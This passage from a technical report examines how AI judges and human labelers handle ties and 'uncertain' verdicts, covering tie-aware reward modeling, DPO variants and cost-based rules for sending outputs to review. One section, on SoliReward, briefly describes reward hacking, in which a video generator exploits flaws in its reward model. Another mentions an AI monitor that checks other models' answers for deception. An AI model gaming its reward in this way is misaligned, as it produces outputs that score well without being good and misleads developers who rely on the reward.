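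The low tie rate is weaker evidence of how certain GPT-5 was, because the prompt required it to always make a choice, with ties "not allowed unless the responses are truly indistinguishable". A neutral instruction, such as the one in *BayesJudge* (2026) to output "C" if two summaries are tied, might have produced more ties.

### Ties that contradict each other

Developers often combine comparisons into a ranking, and ties can make the comparisons contradict each other. A judge might call A and B equal, call B and C equal, and then prefer A to C. A judge's preferences can also be circular (A over B, B over C and C over A), but this seems to be much rarer. Under the forced choice in the summary study, at most 1.7% of sets of three summaries were circular, counting only sets where the judge named consistent winners for all three pairs.

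Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, found that most contradictions involved ties. With the usual method, which records a tie whenever the two orders disagree, Llama-3.1-70B contradicted itself in 15.2% of sets of five responses. The researchers replaced that rule by adding up the probabilities that the judge gave each verdict in the two orders. For example, a judge might give these (invented) probabilities:

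| | A wins | B wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shown first | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| B shown first | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Sum | 1.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

The judge's top verdict is A in one order and B in the other, so the usual method records a tie. The sum favors A because the judge leaned more strongly toward A than toward B. Using the sum reduced contradictions from 15.2% to 4.4% of sets, but agreement with the reference verdicts rose only from 80.4% to 81.6%. Fewer ties mean fewer chances for ties to contradict each other, so a large gain in consistency doesn't imply a similar gain in accuracy.

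Some of these contradictions are also reasonable. Suppose three essays deserve 70, 73 and 76 points, and a judge can detect only differences of at least 5 points. It will correctly report no detectable difference between the first and second or between the second and third, but will rate the third above the first. Brocai and Becker argue that a judge shouldn't lose credit for this.

They also found that a judge whose verdicts often changed when the order was swapped didn't necessarily produce a poor ranking. Gemma-3-4B changed its verdict on 78% of the pairs of school texts, compared with 22% for GPT-5.4-nano, but their rankings matched the teachers' ratings about equally well, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, ranking quality correlated strongly with consistency on the pairs furthest apart (0.90) and only weakly with consistency on the closest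 pairs (0.25). A developer who wants to rank many outputs can therefore tolerate disagreement on close pairs better than one who has to choose between two similar outputs.

### Why tie rates differ so much

In these studies, the share of "tie" or "equal" verdicts ranged from zero to about three-quarters:

| Judge and task | Tie verdicts |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, overall quality of summaries | 0% |
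| GPT-5, chatbot responses | 4% |
| GPT-5-mini, overall quality of summaries, article first | 26% |
| Four judges, summaries on each criterion, with notes | 63–74% |

The breadth of the question probably explains the differences better than instructions to avoid ties. Two summaries can easily both be fluent, but they are rarely identical in overall quality. The judges in the last row were also told to use ties "sparingly", and they still gave them in most comparisons.

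Some judges rarely call ties on broad questions. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 called only 4.25% of comparisons ties, including ties where both responses were bad. The median tie rate among human voters was 11.4% in the Chatbot Arena data analyzed in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026). GPT-4.1 chose the opposite winner from the human voter more often than did an automatic method that called more ties.

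How much a judge reasons before answering can also affect how often it declares a tie. When Zarei and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-120b's reasoning effort from low to medium to high, its share of "Equal" verdicts fell from 12.7% to 5.8% to 2.3%. They ran each setting only once, so the exact figures are uncertain. More reasoning may help a judge find real differences between the outputs, or it may just help it find reasons to prefer one.

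A model gives some probability to every possible score, so developers who turn scores into verdicts must also choose how to get a single score from those probabilities. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared taking GPT-4o's most likely score with taking the average of all scores, weighted by probability. On a 9-point scale, 17% of pairs tied when the most likely score was used. The averages favored the better response in 72% of those pairs. The same probabilities can therefore produce many ties or almost none, depending on how the software converts them to a score.

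The prompt can also change which differences a judge counts. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) studied judges that favored answers with citations. When two answers had the same content but only one displayed sources, GPT-5.5 chose that one 86% of the time in one set of questions. When stricter prompts told them to ignore citations, the judges correctly called many such pairs ties.

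The same prompts also led the judges to miss real differences. In 100 other pairs, both answers were correct, but one included citations and omitted or weakened a step in the evidence. Two human annotators both preferred the other, complete answer in 91 of these pairs. When the prompt put correctness first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 called 28.5% of comparisons ties, probably because neither answer was wrong. Under the strictest prompt, GPT-5.5 chose the complete answer only 2% of the time and called nearly all the rest ties. The judges were still at least 93% accurate when one answer was clearly wrong, so a test with only obvious errors would not have revealed this problem.

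Zhao and colleagues largely fixed the problem by having the model first rewrite each answer as a list of its evidence and reasoning, without the citation display, and then compare the lists. The three commercial judges then chose the complete answer 97% to 100% of the time, but this cost more than five times as much as a single comparison. A cheaper precaution is to test the prompt on pairs that differ only in presentation, where "tie" is right, and on pairs with a modest quality difference that people agree on, where "tie" is a mistake.

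## Training a reward model on ties and unsure labels

The usual formula for training a reward model accepts only wins and losses, so a developer who offers "tie" or "cannot judge" as options has to decide what to do with those labels. The decision affects how far apart the model scores two outputs and sometimes which one it scores higher.

### From comparisons to scores

Write $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the scores, or rewards, that a reward model gives to outputs A and B. The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, turns the gap between them into the probability that a labeler prefers A:

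$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

Here $e$ is about 2.718, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a reward gap of 0.5 gives 62%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

Training starts from labeled pairs. For each pair, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l),$$

where $w$ is the output that the labeler preferred and $l$ is the other one. If the model scores A three points above B, the loss is 0.05 when the labeler preferred A and 3.05 when the labeler preferred B. Training adjusts the scores to lower the average loss. If 62% of labelers prefer A, the loss is lowest at a gap of 0.5, so close votes produce small gaps and lopsided votes produce large ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes this as the most common objective for reward models.

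A single label always pushes the two responses' scores apart, even if the labeler was almost guessing. Opposing labels cancel out only if the training data contains enough of them on similar pairs.

### Two formulas that allow ties

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, describe two older extensions of Bradley-Terry. Rao and Kupper (1967) assumed that people can't perceive very small differences and call a tie when the difference they perceive is below a threshold. Their formula is

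$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + \theta e^{r_B}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{(\theta^2 - 1)\, e^{r_A} e^{r_B}}{(e^{r_A} + \theta e^{r_B})(e^{r_B} + \theta e^{r_A})}$$

where $\theta$ is at least 1 and $\log\theta$ is the threshold. Swapping A and B gives the probability that B wins. At $\theta = 1$, ties disappear and the formula becomes Bradley-Terry.

Davidson (1970) wanted the ratio between the two outputs' chances of winning to depend only on their rewards, as it does in Bradley-Terry. He also made the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning:

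$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B} + 2\nu e^{(r_A + r_B)/2}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\nu e^{(r_A + r_B)/2}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B} + 2\nu e^{(r_A + r_B)/2}}$$

The parameter $\nu$ controls how common ties are, and $\nu = 0$ gives Bradley-Terry again. Chen and colleagues set $\theta = 3$ and $\nu = 1$, so that equally good outputs tie half the time under either formula. With those settings, a small gap and a large gap give these probabilities:

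| Formula | A wins, gap 0.5 | Tie, gap 0.5 | B wins, gap 0.5 | A wins, gap 3 | Tie, gap 3 | B wins, gap 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 62% | – | 38% | 95% | – | 5% |
| Rao-Kupper | 35% | 48% | 17% | 87% | 11% | 2% |
| Davidson | 32% | 49% | 19% | 67% | 30% | 3% |

The two extensions give nearly the same predictions for the close pair but not for the clear one, where Davidson's formula still predicts 30% ties. Among decided verdicts at a gap of 3, A wins about 20 times as often as B under both Bradley-Terry and Davidson, but 53 times as often under Rao-Kupper. As *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) points out, Davidson's formula, unlike Rao-Kupper's, separates whether there is a winner from who it is. This difference matters for developers who drop ties.

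### What forced choices do to the learned gap

Most preference datasets come from forced choices. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, argue that a model trained on them underestimates how strongly people prefer the better response. The derivation has three steps:

1. People's real judgments follow the Rao-Kupper formula, with a true gap of $\Delta$ between A and B.
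2. Labelers who would have called a tie but have to choose pick each response half the time. The share who choose A is therefore $P(A \text{ wins}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(\text{tie})$.
3. With unlimited data, the Bradley-Terry model settles on the gap $\hat\Delta$ that reproduces this share.

Solving for that gap gives

$$\hat\Delta = \Delta + \log\frac{2\theta + (1+\theta^2)e^{-\Delta}}{1+\theta^2 + 2\theta e^{-\Delta}}.$$

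When A is better, the logarithm is negative, so the learned gap is too small. Take $\theta = 3$ and a true gap of 0.5. About 35% of people prefer A and 48% see a tie, so 59% choose A when forced to choose. This gives a Bradley-Terry gap of only 0.38. With the same $\theta$, a true gap of 3 shrinks to 2.54.

The better response still gets the higher score, but the size of the gap affects how the chatbot is later trained, because developers usually balance reward against a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. If every gap shrank by the same percentage, developers could compensate by weakening the penalty. But the small gap in this example shrinks by 25% and the large one by 15%, so training would give fine distinctions too little weight compared with obvious ones.

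The learned gap of 0.38 correctly predicts that 59% of people will choose A when forced to pick. It is too small only if Rao-Kupper describes how people really compare responses. The formula also can't hold exactly for three responses to one prompt. If A leads B by 1.5 and B leads C by 1.5, the formula gives learned gaps of 1.18 between A and B, 1.18 between B and C, and 2.54 between A and C. But a model with one score per response must make the last gap the sum of the other two, which is 2.36.

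To test the idea, Liu, Ge and Zhu made up a reward function and used the Rao-Kupper formula to generate preferences, including ties. They then trained one network on this data and an identical network on a copy in which they had settled each tie at random. The network trained on the data with ties estimated reward gaps that were closer to the true gaps, by an average of 0.02 at $\theta = 2$ and 0.04 at $\theta = 10$.

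This result shows that a model with the right formula beats one with the wrong formula. It can't show that real labelers have a Rao-Kupper threshold, or that they choose at random with equal odds when they see no difference, because the researchers built both assumptions into the data. The second assumption is especially doubtful, because people who guess can favor the same answer, as they did in the survey question on the Monetary Control Act.

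Suppose that two responses are equally good, half of labelers would call them tied, and 80% of those labelers pick the longer response when they have to choose. If the other half split evenly, 65% of all labelers choose the longer response, and a Bradley-Terry model learns a gap of 0.62 in its favor instead of zero. Using the formula in reverse to correct for forced choices would widen the gap to 0.81. A tie option would have prevented this error, but not for the reason given in the derivation.

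### Early tie-aware training

The first tests on language models, in 2024, mostly used *direct preference optimization* (DPO). This method trains the chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. It treats a response's reward as

$$r = \beta \log \frac{\pi(\text{response})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{response})}$$

In direct preference optimization (DPO), the reward for a response is $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. Here $\pi$ is the probability that the chatbot being trained writes the response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the original model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the chatbot close to the original model. Putting these rewards into the Bradley-Terry model gives ordinary DPO, and using the Rao-Kupper or Davidson model instead gives a version that accounts for ties.

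Liu, Ge and Zhu had no human-labeled ties, so they asked two AI models whether the two responses in each pair from a public Anthropic dataset were equally good. Out of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama3-70b labeled 847 as ties and Qwen2-72b labeled 3,553. The tie-aware version of DPO had its largest advantage over ordinary DPO when the training set consisted entirely of ties. But in that case, ordinary DPO was trained to prefer responses that the AI labeler had judged no better than the alternatives. Ordinary DPO trained with the ties removed would have been a stronger baseline.

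Chen and colleagues compared training on clear pairs alone with training that also included ties. For translation, they had a model write 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For summaries, they used an earlier DPO model to pick out the near-ties. Adding ties to ordinary DPO made its output worse. The tie-aware versions of DPO avoided this loss. Their output was only about as good as that of ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs alone, but they stayed closer to the original model.

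The tie-aware versions were also much better at recognizing ties. In one setting, the Rao-Kupper version correctly identified 72% of new tied pairs, compared with 33% for ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs. It was less accurate on clear pairs, though, at 75% against 87%. Ordinary DPO trained only on clear pairs was very confident even about ties, giving nearly all of them a preference probability close to 0 or 1.

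Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *TODO*, tested another version based on Rao-Kupper, partly on votes by people in Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers. They measured how often the trained model favored the better response in new pairs without ties:

| Training data | Ordinary DPO | Tie-aware version |
|---|---|---|
| Arena votes without ties | 77.5% | 76.8% |
| Arena votes with 17% ties | 76.3% | 78.5% |

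The best result beats ordinary DPO without ties by one percentage point, which could easily be chance. In other tests, much of the gain seems to have come from the changed formula rather than the ties. When Guo and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on AI-scored data with no ties, the tie-aware version averaged 71.0% on six benchmarks and ordinary DPO averaged 66.2%. Making a fifth of the data ties raised the tie-aware average only to 71.2%. Even without ties, the Rao-Kupper formula requires a wider gap between two responses for a win to count as likely, which may explain the gain.

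### Ties labeled by people

The largest test with human-labeled ties comes from video generation. For *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) hired professional annotators to compare 182,000 pairs of AI-generated videos. The annotators chose "A wins", "Ties" or "B wins" on visual quality, motion quality and how well the video matched the prompt. Three people judged each pair, and a reviewer settled disagreements.

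The team trained one reward model with Bradley-Terry and another with Rao-Kupper, then compared both with human labels on new videos:

| Judged on | Ties included, Bradley-Terry | Ties included, Rao-Kupper | Ties excluded, Bradley-Terry | Ties excluded, Rao-Kupper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | 52.3% | 60.5% | 77.1% | 76.3% |
| Motion quality | 59.4% | 64.6% | 73.5% | 72.4% |
| Match to the prompt | 53.1% | 53.6% | 71.6% | 72.1% |
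| Overall quality | 61.2% | 61.5% | 72.6% | 73.4% |

Training on tie labels made the model better at recognizing ties in visual and motion quality, but hardly changed how often it picked the right winner. The comparison was fair to the Bradley-Terry model because the team counted small score differences as ties, using the cutoff that worked best for each model.

A reward model that recognizes ties could still be more useful in training, even if it picks no more winners. Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *SoliReward*, tested this with a different kind of tie. Their annotators marked single videos "pass" or "fail", and the researchers turned these marks into pairs. A pass beat a fail, and two passes counted as a tie, with half a win each. They then used the reward models to train a video generator:

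| Measure | Without ties | With ties |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's accuracy | 77.6% | 78.3% |
| Generator's score for realistic people | 0.869 | 0.900 |
| Generator's score for motion quality | 0.17 | 0.33 |

The reward models were almost equally accurate, but the one trained with ties produced a better generator. Lian and colleagues attribute this to less *reward hacking*, in which a generator learns to exploit flaws in the reward model. Wins and losses only require good videos to score above bad ones, so a reward model trained on them alone may give a few good videos extremely high scores because of an irrelevant feature, which the generator then learns to copy. Ties between good videos keep their scores close, leaving fewer extreme scores to exploit. The table compares single results without error ranges, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

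Lian and colleagues did not treat two failed videos as tied, because the "fail" marks don't show which is worse. One might have a slightly bent finger and the other a missing head. The same problem arises when a developer records a "both bad" answer on a comparison form as a tie.

*Reward Lightning* (2026), a paper on faster video generation, trains its reward model on human choices with the same Rao-Kupper formula and the same setting, $\theta = 5$.

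### How often people call ties

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* found a median tie rate of 11.4% on Chatbot Arena among pairs of models with at least 200 decided votes. Ties were more common between closely matched models, and the median tie rate rose to 21.1% where the winner's share of decided votes was 60% or less. Across all pairs, the correlation between tie rate and winning margin was −0.575.

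Rates are similar in some other human data. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) analyzes nearly 14,000 comparisons of arguments, in which people called ties 14% of the time on logic, 16% on dialectic and 18% on rhetoric. Some of the language models tested on the same task called ties 63% to 74% of the time. Llama and Qwen had called ties on only about 0.5% and 2% of the Anthropic pairs. AI-labeled ties are therefore a poor substitute for human ones, because models can call ties far more or far less often than people do.

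*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) found that a question's difficulty and subjectivity predicted arena voters' ties better than how close the two models' ratings were. Leaving ties out when updating the ratings made predictions of later votes, including ties, 1% to 3% more accurate in relative terms.

Both accounts can be right. A correlation of −0.575 explains about a third of the variation in tie rates between pairs of models, so the question could explain much of the rest. If a user asks for the capital of France, a strong model and a weak one will both answer "Paris", and the user will probably call a tie. That tie reveals little about which model is better in general. But a reward model scores individual responses, and these two are equally good, so it should be trained on the tie.

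Tie rates also matter when choosing $\theta$. Under Rao-Kupper, equally good outputs tie with probability $(\theta-1)/(\theta+1)$, so the video researchers' setting of 5 implies that people call ties on 67% of equally good pairs, while the setting used by Guo and colleagues implies 24%. Both teams fixed $\theta$ in advance. A developer with human-labeled ties can instead estimate it during training, but a single value may not be enough. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) found that one tie parameter couldn't describe ties across all pairs of chatbots, and let it vary by pair.

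### Four ways to treat a tie

A developer can drop ties, count each as half a win for both sides, model them with an extra parameter, or assign them to one side. If the developer models them with the right formula and has enough data, the learned gap equals the true one. The table shows the gaps that Bradley-Terry would learn under the other three treatments, with $\theta = 3$ and $\nu = 1$:

| How people judge | True gap | Ties dropped | Half a win each | Ties given to B |
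|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao-Kupper | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.38 | −0.60 |
| Rao-Kupper | 3 | 3.98 | 2.54 | 1.90 |
| Davidson | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.77 |
| Davidson | 3 | 3.00 | 1.50 | 0.70 |

Dropping ties doesn't distort the gap if people judge as Davidson assumed, but exaggerates it if they judge as Rao and Kupper assumed. Counting each tie as half a win for each side shrinks the gap under both formulas. On average, this has the same effect as forcing labelers to break ties with a fair coin, but without the random noise. Only assigning ties to one side can reverse the ranking, as it does here for the small gap.

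The treatment also affects how many votes an evaluator needs to establish that one model is better than another. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* calculated this for a closely matched pair of Arena models, at the 10th percentile of winning margins:

| Treatment of ties | Winner's lead over 50% | Judgments needed |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 13.3 points | 186 |
| Half a win each | 10.5 points | 300 |
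| Counted against one fixed model | 9.3 points | 385 |

The first row understates how many votes are needed when ties are dropped, because its 186 judgments exclude ties. At a tie rate of 21%, an evaluator would have to collect about 236 votes to get 186 that aren't ties.

Dropping ties instead of counting them as half may make little difference. *RENEW* (2026) compared the two when training models to predict what happens next in simple puzzle games, and found small, inconsistent effects, most of them within the margin of error. But the labels came from a program that knew the right outcome, and its ties were exact, so the test doesn't cover people who call ties loosely.

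Developers can also combine treatments. *TasteRoute* (2026), which chooses a video generator to suit the user, took the most common verdict on each pair of videos. If that verdict was a tie, it counted as half a win for each video. If no verdict was more common than the others, *TasteRoute* dropped the pair as ambiguous. This separates agreement that two videos are equal from disagreement about which is better.

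### "Uncertain" in chest X-ray labels

Medical researchers face the same choice with single items. Manzo and Ive (2025), in *Hesitation is defeat?*, trained a language model to detect edema, a build-up of fluid, from written reports on chest X-rays. Software had labeled each report "positive", "negative" or "uncertain" based on the radiologist's wording. Phrases such as "cannot be ruled out" counted as uncertain. Of the 64,003 training reports, 26,093 were positive, 25,133 negative and 12,777 uncertain.

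Earlier researchers had tried ignoring the uncertain labels, treating them all as positive or all as negative, and keeping them as a third class. Manzo and Ive compared the all-positive and all-negative versions with a new one that assigned each uncertain report at random. The same reports give a model quite different impressions of how common edema is:

| Treatment of "uncertain" | Share of training labels that are positive |
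|---|---|
| Positive | 61% |
| Ignored | 51% |
| Split at random | 51% |
| Negative | 41% |

Splitting unsure labels at random gives the same overall rate as ignoring them, but it also teaches the model to predict about 50% for reports that say "cannot be ruled out". If researchers ignore the labels, the model never trains on such wording and may become too confident about it, as ordinary DPO did with ties.

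Which treatment is most accurate depends on what share of the uncertain patients had edema. If 30% did, the best training target for those reports would be 0.3, which none of the treatments in the table provides. Checking a sample would give the right figure, as with half marks for an AI judge's "uncertain" verdicts. Labeling every uncertain item "harmful" will make a harmful-content classifier stricter, which its developer may want, but its scores will overstate the probability of harm.

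### Why "equally good" and "cannot judge" need different treatment

Labelers call more ties when two outputs are close in quality, so a tie is evidence about the outputs' reward scores. Under either tie formula, a tie is most likely when the two scores are equal, so training on a tie label pulls them closer together.

A "cannot judge" label may be unrelated to the gap in quality between the two responses. Suppose a labeler can't read medical statistics and chooses "cannot judge" on every comparison that depends on them. The labeler is then as likely to choose it when the two responses are equally good as when one of them is dangerously wrong. A label that is equally likely at every gap can't help a model estimate the gap, so the right treatment is to leave it out of the loss.

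Recording an unsure label as a tie can seriously distort a reward model's scores. Suppose response A gives the correct dose of a drug, response B gives ten times that dose, and the reward model already scores A three points higher. In Bradley-Terry training, another label in favor of A would widen the gap only slightly, because the model already predicts that label. A "cannot judge" recorded as half a win each would push the gap toward zero about nine and a half times as hard as the correct label would widen it. Under Rao-Kupper with $\theta = 3$, a false tie would push between six and seven times as hard as a correct label. A few labelers who don't know the right dose could therefore cancel the effect of correct labels from many who do.

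Some forms make it impossible to separate ties from unsure labels afterwards. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), one prompt told the AI judge to answer "D" if two outputs were equally good or if it couldn't decide between them. A "both bad" vote is a judgment of absolute quality, but Bradley-Terry uses only the gap between two scores. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) counts Arena ties as half a win for each model but excludes "both bad" votes. A reward model could learn from such votes if the developer also trained it on pass/fail labels for single responses.

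A "cannot judge" label carries some information if labelers choose it more often on close pairs. A developer can check this by giving experts a sample of the pairs that labelers couldn't judge. If the experts mostly see little difference, it is reasonable to treat the label as a weak tie, but if they mostly see a clear winner, their verdicts should replace it. Dropping every such pair is also a problem, because the reward model might then learn only from comparisons on easier subjects and still have to score medical answers after training.

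## Deciding what happens after an uncertain verdict

When a grader checking outputs for violations answers "uncertain", the developer can clear the output, treat it as a violation, leave it out of the statistics, or send it to another grader or a person. Graders need to know which of these the developer will do, because it determines when "uncertain" is the right answer.

### Four consequences

| What "uncertain" leads to | When a careful grader should choose it | What the developer risks |
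|---|---|---|
| The output is cleared | Only if they would otherwise have cleared it | Releasing real violations |
| The output counts as a violation | Only if they would otherwise have flagged it | Blocking harmless outputs |
| The output leaves the statistics | When a guess would distort the figures | Figures that describe only the easy outputs |
| A second grader or a person decides | When a likely mistake would cost more than a review | Expense and delay |

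Published schemes use all four. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) had an AI monitor look for deception in other models' answers and counted cases with insufficient evidence as not deceptive. Zhang and colleagues, who checked answers against OpenAI's Model Spec, counted "ambiguous" as a problem. In the German study of medical answers, Philipp and colleagues dropped physicians' abstentions before counting votes, then asked another physician to rate questions that still had no majority. Krstajic and colleagues suggest that toxicologists send every compound with an "uncertain" prediction to the laboratory.

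Suppose a grader thinks there is a 60% chance that the loan answer breaks the rule, and would flag it under a forced choice. If "uncertain" clears the answer, the grader should still flag it, because choosing "uncertain" would release an answer they think should be stopped. If "uncertain" sends the answer to review instead, a grader with the same belief may do better to choose it than to give either verdict.

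### When a review is worth its cost

In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), Chow worked out when a system should decline to decide. His rule compares the expected loss from each possible decision. In *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011), Hu gives a version in which one kind of mistake can count as worse than the other.

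Let $p$ be the probability that an output breaks the rule. A wrong flag costs $a$, a wrong clearance costs $b$, and a review costs $r$ and always finds the right answer. The expected costs are then:

- $a(1-p)$ for flagging the output
- $bp$ for clearing it
- $r$ for sending it to review.

Without a review option, flagging is cheaper than clearing when $a(1-p) < bp$, which means that $p$ is above $a/(a+b)$. With the option, flagging is cheaper than reviewing when $a(1-p) < r$, and clearing is cheaper than reviewing when $bp < r$. The grader should therefore

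- flag if $p > 1 - r/a$
- clear if $p < r/b$
- send the output to review if $p$ is in between.

There is a middle range only if $r/b$ is less than $1 - r/a$, which simplifies to

$$r < \frac{ab}{a+b}.$$

The right-hand side is the highest expected cost of a forced choice, which occurs when flagging and clearing have equal expected costs. A review that costs more than this is never worthwhile.

Suppose we assign a loss of 10 to a wrong flag, 40 to a wrong clearance and 2 to a review. Under a forced choice, the grader should flag any answer that is at least 20% likely to be a violation (10/50). With review available, it should flag only above 80%, clear only below 5%, and send the rest to review. Review would be worthwhile for some answers as long as its loss stayed below 8. The loan answer is 60% likely to be a violation, so flagging it has an expected loss of 4 and clearing it has one of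 24. It should go to review, where the loss is 2.

Graders don't need exact probabilities to follow the rule. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that once an output is known to be above the upper cutoff, it doesn't matter whether its probability is 88% or 96%. A form can therefore ask graders to choose among three probability ranges.

### Why outright flags should fall

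In this example, offering a review raises the cutoff for flagging from 0.2 to 0.8. Fewer outputs should then receive an outright flag, even if the grader has perfect judgment. Take an invented batch of 1,000 outputs:

| Chance of a violation | Outputs | Forced choice | With review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 700 | Clear | Clear |
| 10% | 150 | Clear | Review |
| 40% | 100 | Flag | Review |
| 96% | 50 | Flag | Flag |

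Outright flags fall from 150 to 50, and the number of wrong ones falls from 62 to 2. The 250 reviews find another 55 violations, so the scheme catches 103 of the 117 violations in the batch, compared with 88 under the forced choice. The total cost falls from 1,780 to 1,080, including 500 for the reviews. An evaluator who looked only at outright flags would think the graders had become much more lenient.

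The not proven verdict was legally an acquittal, so under the cost rule it has the same expected cost as not guilty, $bp$. Adding it leaves the cutoff for conviction at $a/(a+b)$, so the rule doesn't predict the fall in guilty votes in the mock-jury experiments.

The same applies to a grading scheme that clears "uncertain" outputs. If "uncertain" leads to review instead, the developer should expect fewer outright flags.

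### Mistaken reviewers and mistaken probabilities

Reviewers make mistakes, which makes review less attractive. Suppose they miss 10% of violations and wrongly flag 5% of acceptable outputs. At the same costs as before, a review now costs 6 on average for a violation and 2.5 for an acceptable output. Hu's general formula allows the cost of review to differ in this way. The grader should now flag outputs with a violation probability above 0.56 and clear those below 0.07, so fewer cases go to review. A developer can estimate reviewers' error rates by including outputs with known correct verdicts in the review queue.

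The rule also depends on accurate probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites earlier research showing that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probabilities are badly estimated. Suppose an AI judge gives a 96% probability of a violation to a group of outputs, but only 70% of them are violations. Under Chow's rule, the judge would flag them all, at an expected cost of 3 each, when a review would have cost 2.

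AI judges can be overconfident. In *Cherry-pick Override*, a panel of AI judges rejected the claim "face masks cause hypoxia" with an average confidence of 0.96, although its label in the dataset was "conflicting".

### Setting the cutoffs from data

Developers often can't quantify how bad each kind of mistake is. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a method that doesn't require them to. The developer sets a performance requirement for each class, and a search finds the two cutoffs that meet both requirements.

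Newer methods choose cutoffs for AI judges and put a statistical limit on the errors that remain. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, tested one such method on judges that decided whether answers to factual questions were correct. The judge could say only "true" or "false". Software then read the probabilities the judge gave the two words and accepted the verdict only if the gap between those probabilities was large enough. The method therefore doesn't rely on judges choosing "uncertain", which many rarely do.

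The method works in four steps:

1. The judge grades a calibration set of answers whose correctness is already known.
2. For each possible cutoff, the software counts the verdicts it would accept and how many of them are wrong.
3. It calculates an upper limit for the true error rate, so that the limit is too low at most 5% of the time.
4. It picks the cutoff that accepts the most verdicts while keeping this limit below the developer's target.

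The limit allows for luck in a small sample. If 10 of 200 accepted verdicts are wrong, the observed error rate is 5%, but the upper limit is about 8%. Even with no errors, it takes at least 59 accepted verdicts to bring the limit below 5%.

If the judge is too unsure, the system searches the web, gives the judge the top three results and asks again. If the new verdict passes a second cutoff, the system accepts it. Otherwise, the system abstains. With a target error rate of 20%, searching raised one judge's coverage on a set of questions from 7% to 82%. But for 14% to 29% of answers, the judge became less certain after reading the results.

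The target largely determines how much work is left for people. These are the shares of verdicts that the system accepted from a 14-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3-14B, when it graded a smaller model's answers:

| Question set | 5% target | 10% target | 20% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 21% | 78% | 100% |
| PopQA | 19% | 89% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 2% | 26% | 86% |
| NQ-Open | 0% | 5% | 81% |

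Across all 32 combinations of judge, answering model and question set, coverage at the 5% error target never exceeded 21%. A developer who wanted that error rate would have had to send at least 79 of every 100 answers to people. Badshah and colleagues didn't test how well people would have handled these answers.

The average error rate among accepted verdicts stayed at or below the target in every combination, but the guarantee has conditions:

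- The new answers must come from the same source as the calibration set. If the developer changes the task, the judge or the model that it grades, the cutoffs need recalibrating.
- The proof covers cutoffs fixed in advance. Choosing the best of many pairs on the same data weakens it, so the researchers also report a stricter version that corrects for the search.
- Its idea of an error is only as good as the known answers. Here, another AI model had decided which answers matched the reference. When the researchers required an exact match in wording instead, coverage on NQ-Open at a 15% target fell from 56% to zero.

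Web results also change over time. When the researchers repeated their searches three months later, fewer than half of the pages matched the original results, but error rates stayed below the target on the two question sets they checked.

A limit on overall errors can be misleading when violations are rare. If 3% of outputs break a rule, a judge that clears every output is wrong only 3% of the time, so it could meet a 5% limit without catching any violations. A developer who wants to find violations should therefore set separate limits for flags and clearances, as the 2018 method does for its two classes. This takes more calibration data, because at least 59 of the accepted verdicts must be flags to establish a 5% limit on wrong flags.

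*When the Model Shouldn't Cite*, by Rushdi, Khan and Akengin, uses disagreement among model outputs instead of a judge's stated probabilities. The system checks quotations from the Qur'an and hadiths, the reported sayings of Muhammad. It combines seven sets of model outputs and abstains when too many disagree with the majority. Its cutoff comes from a similar upper limit, corrected for the search. The system doesn't need access to a model's probabilities, but it can't detect a mistake that all seven sets share.

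### Choosing who gives the second opinion

In the German medical study, two physicians rated five AI answers to each of 3,600 questions. At first, 2,770 of the 18,000 answers had no majority. A rating from another physician settled 2,537 of them, or 92%.

Adding another vote also turned 120 apparently settled answers into ties. A third vote can't turn two matching votes into a tie, so only one physician could have given a verdict on these answers at first. The study dropped abstentions before counting, so that single vote counted as a majority. A scheme that leaves out "uncertain" votes should also require a minimum number of verdicts. Otherwise, one confident grader can decide a case that others found too hard.

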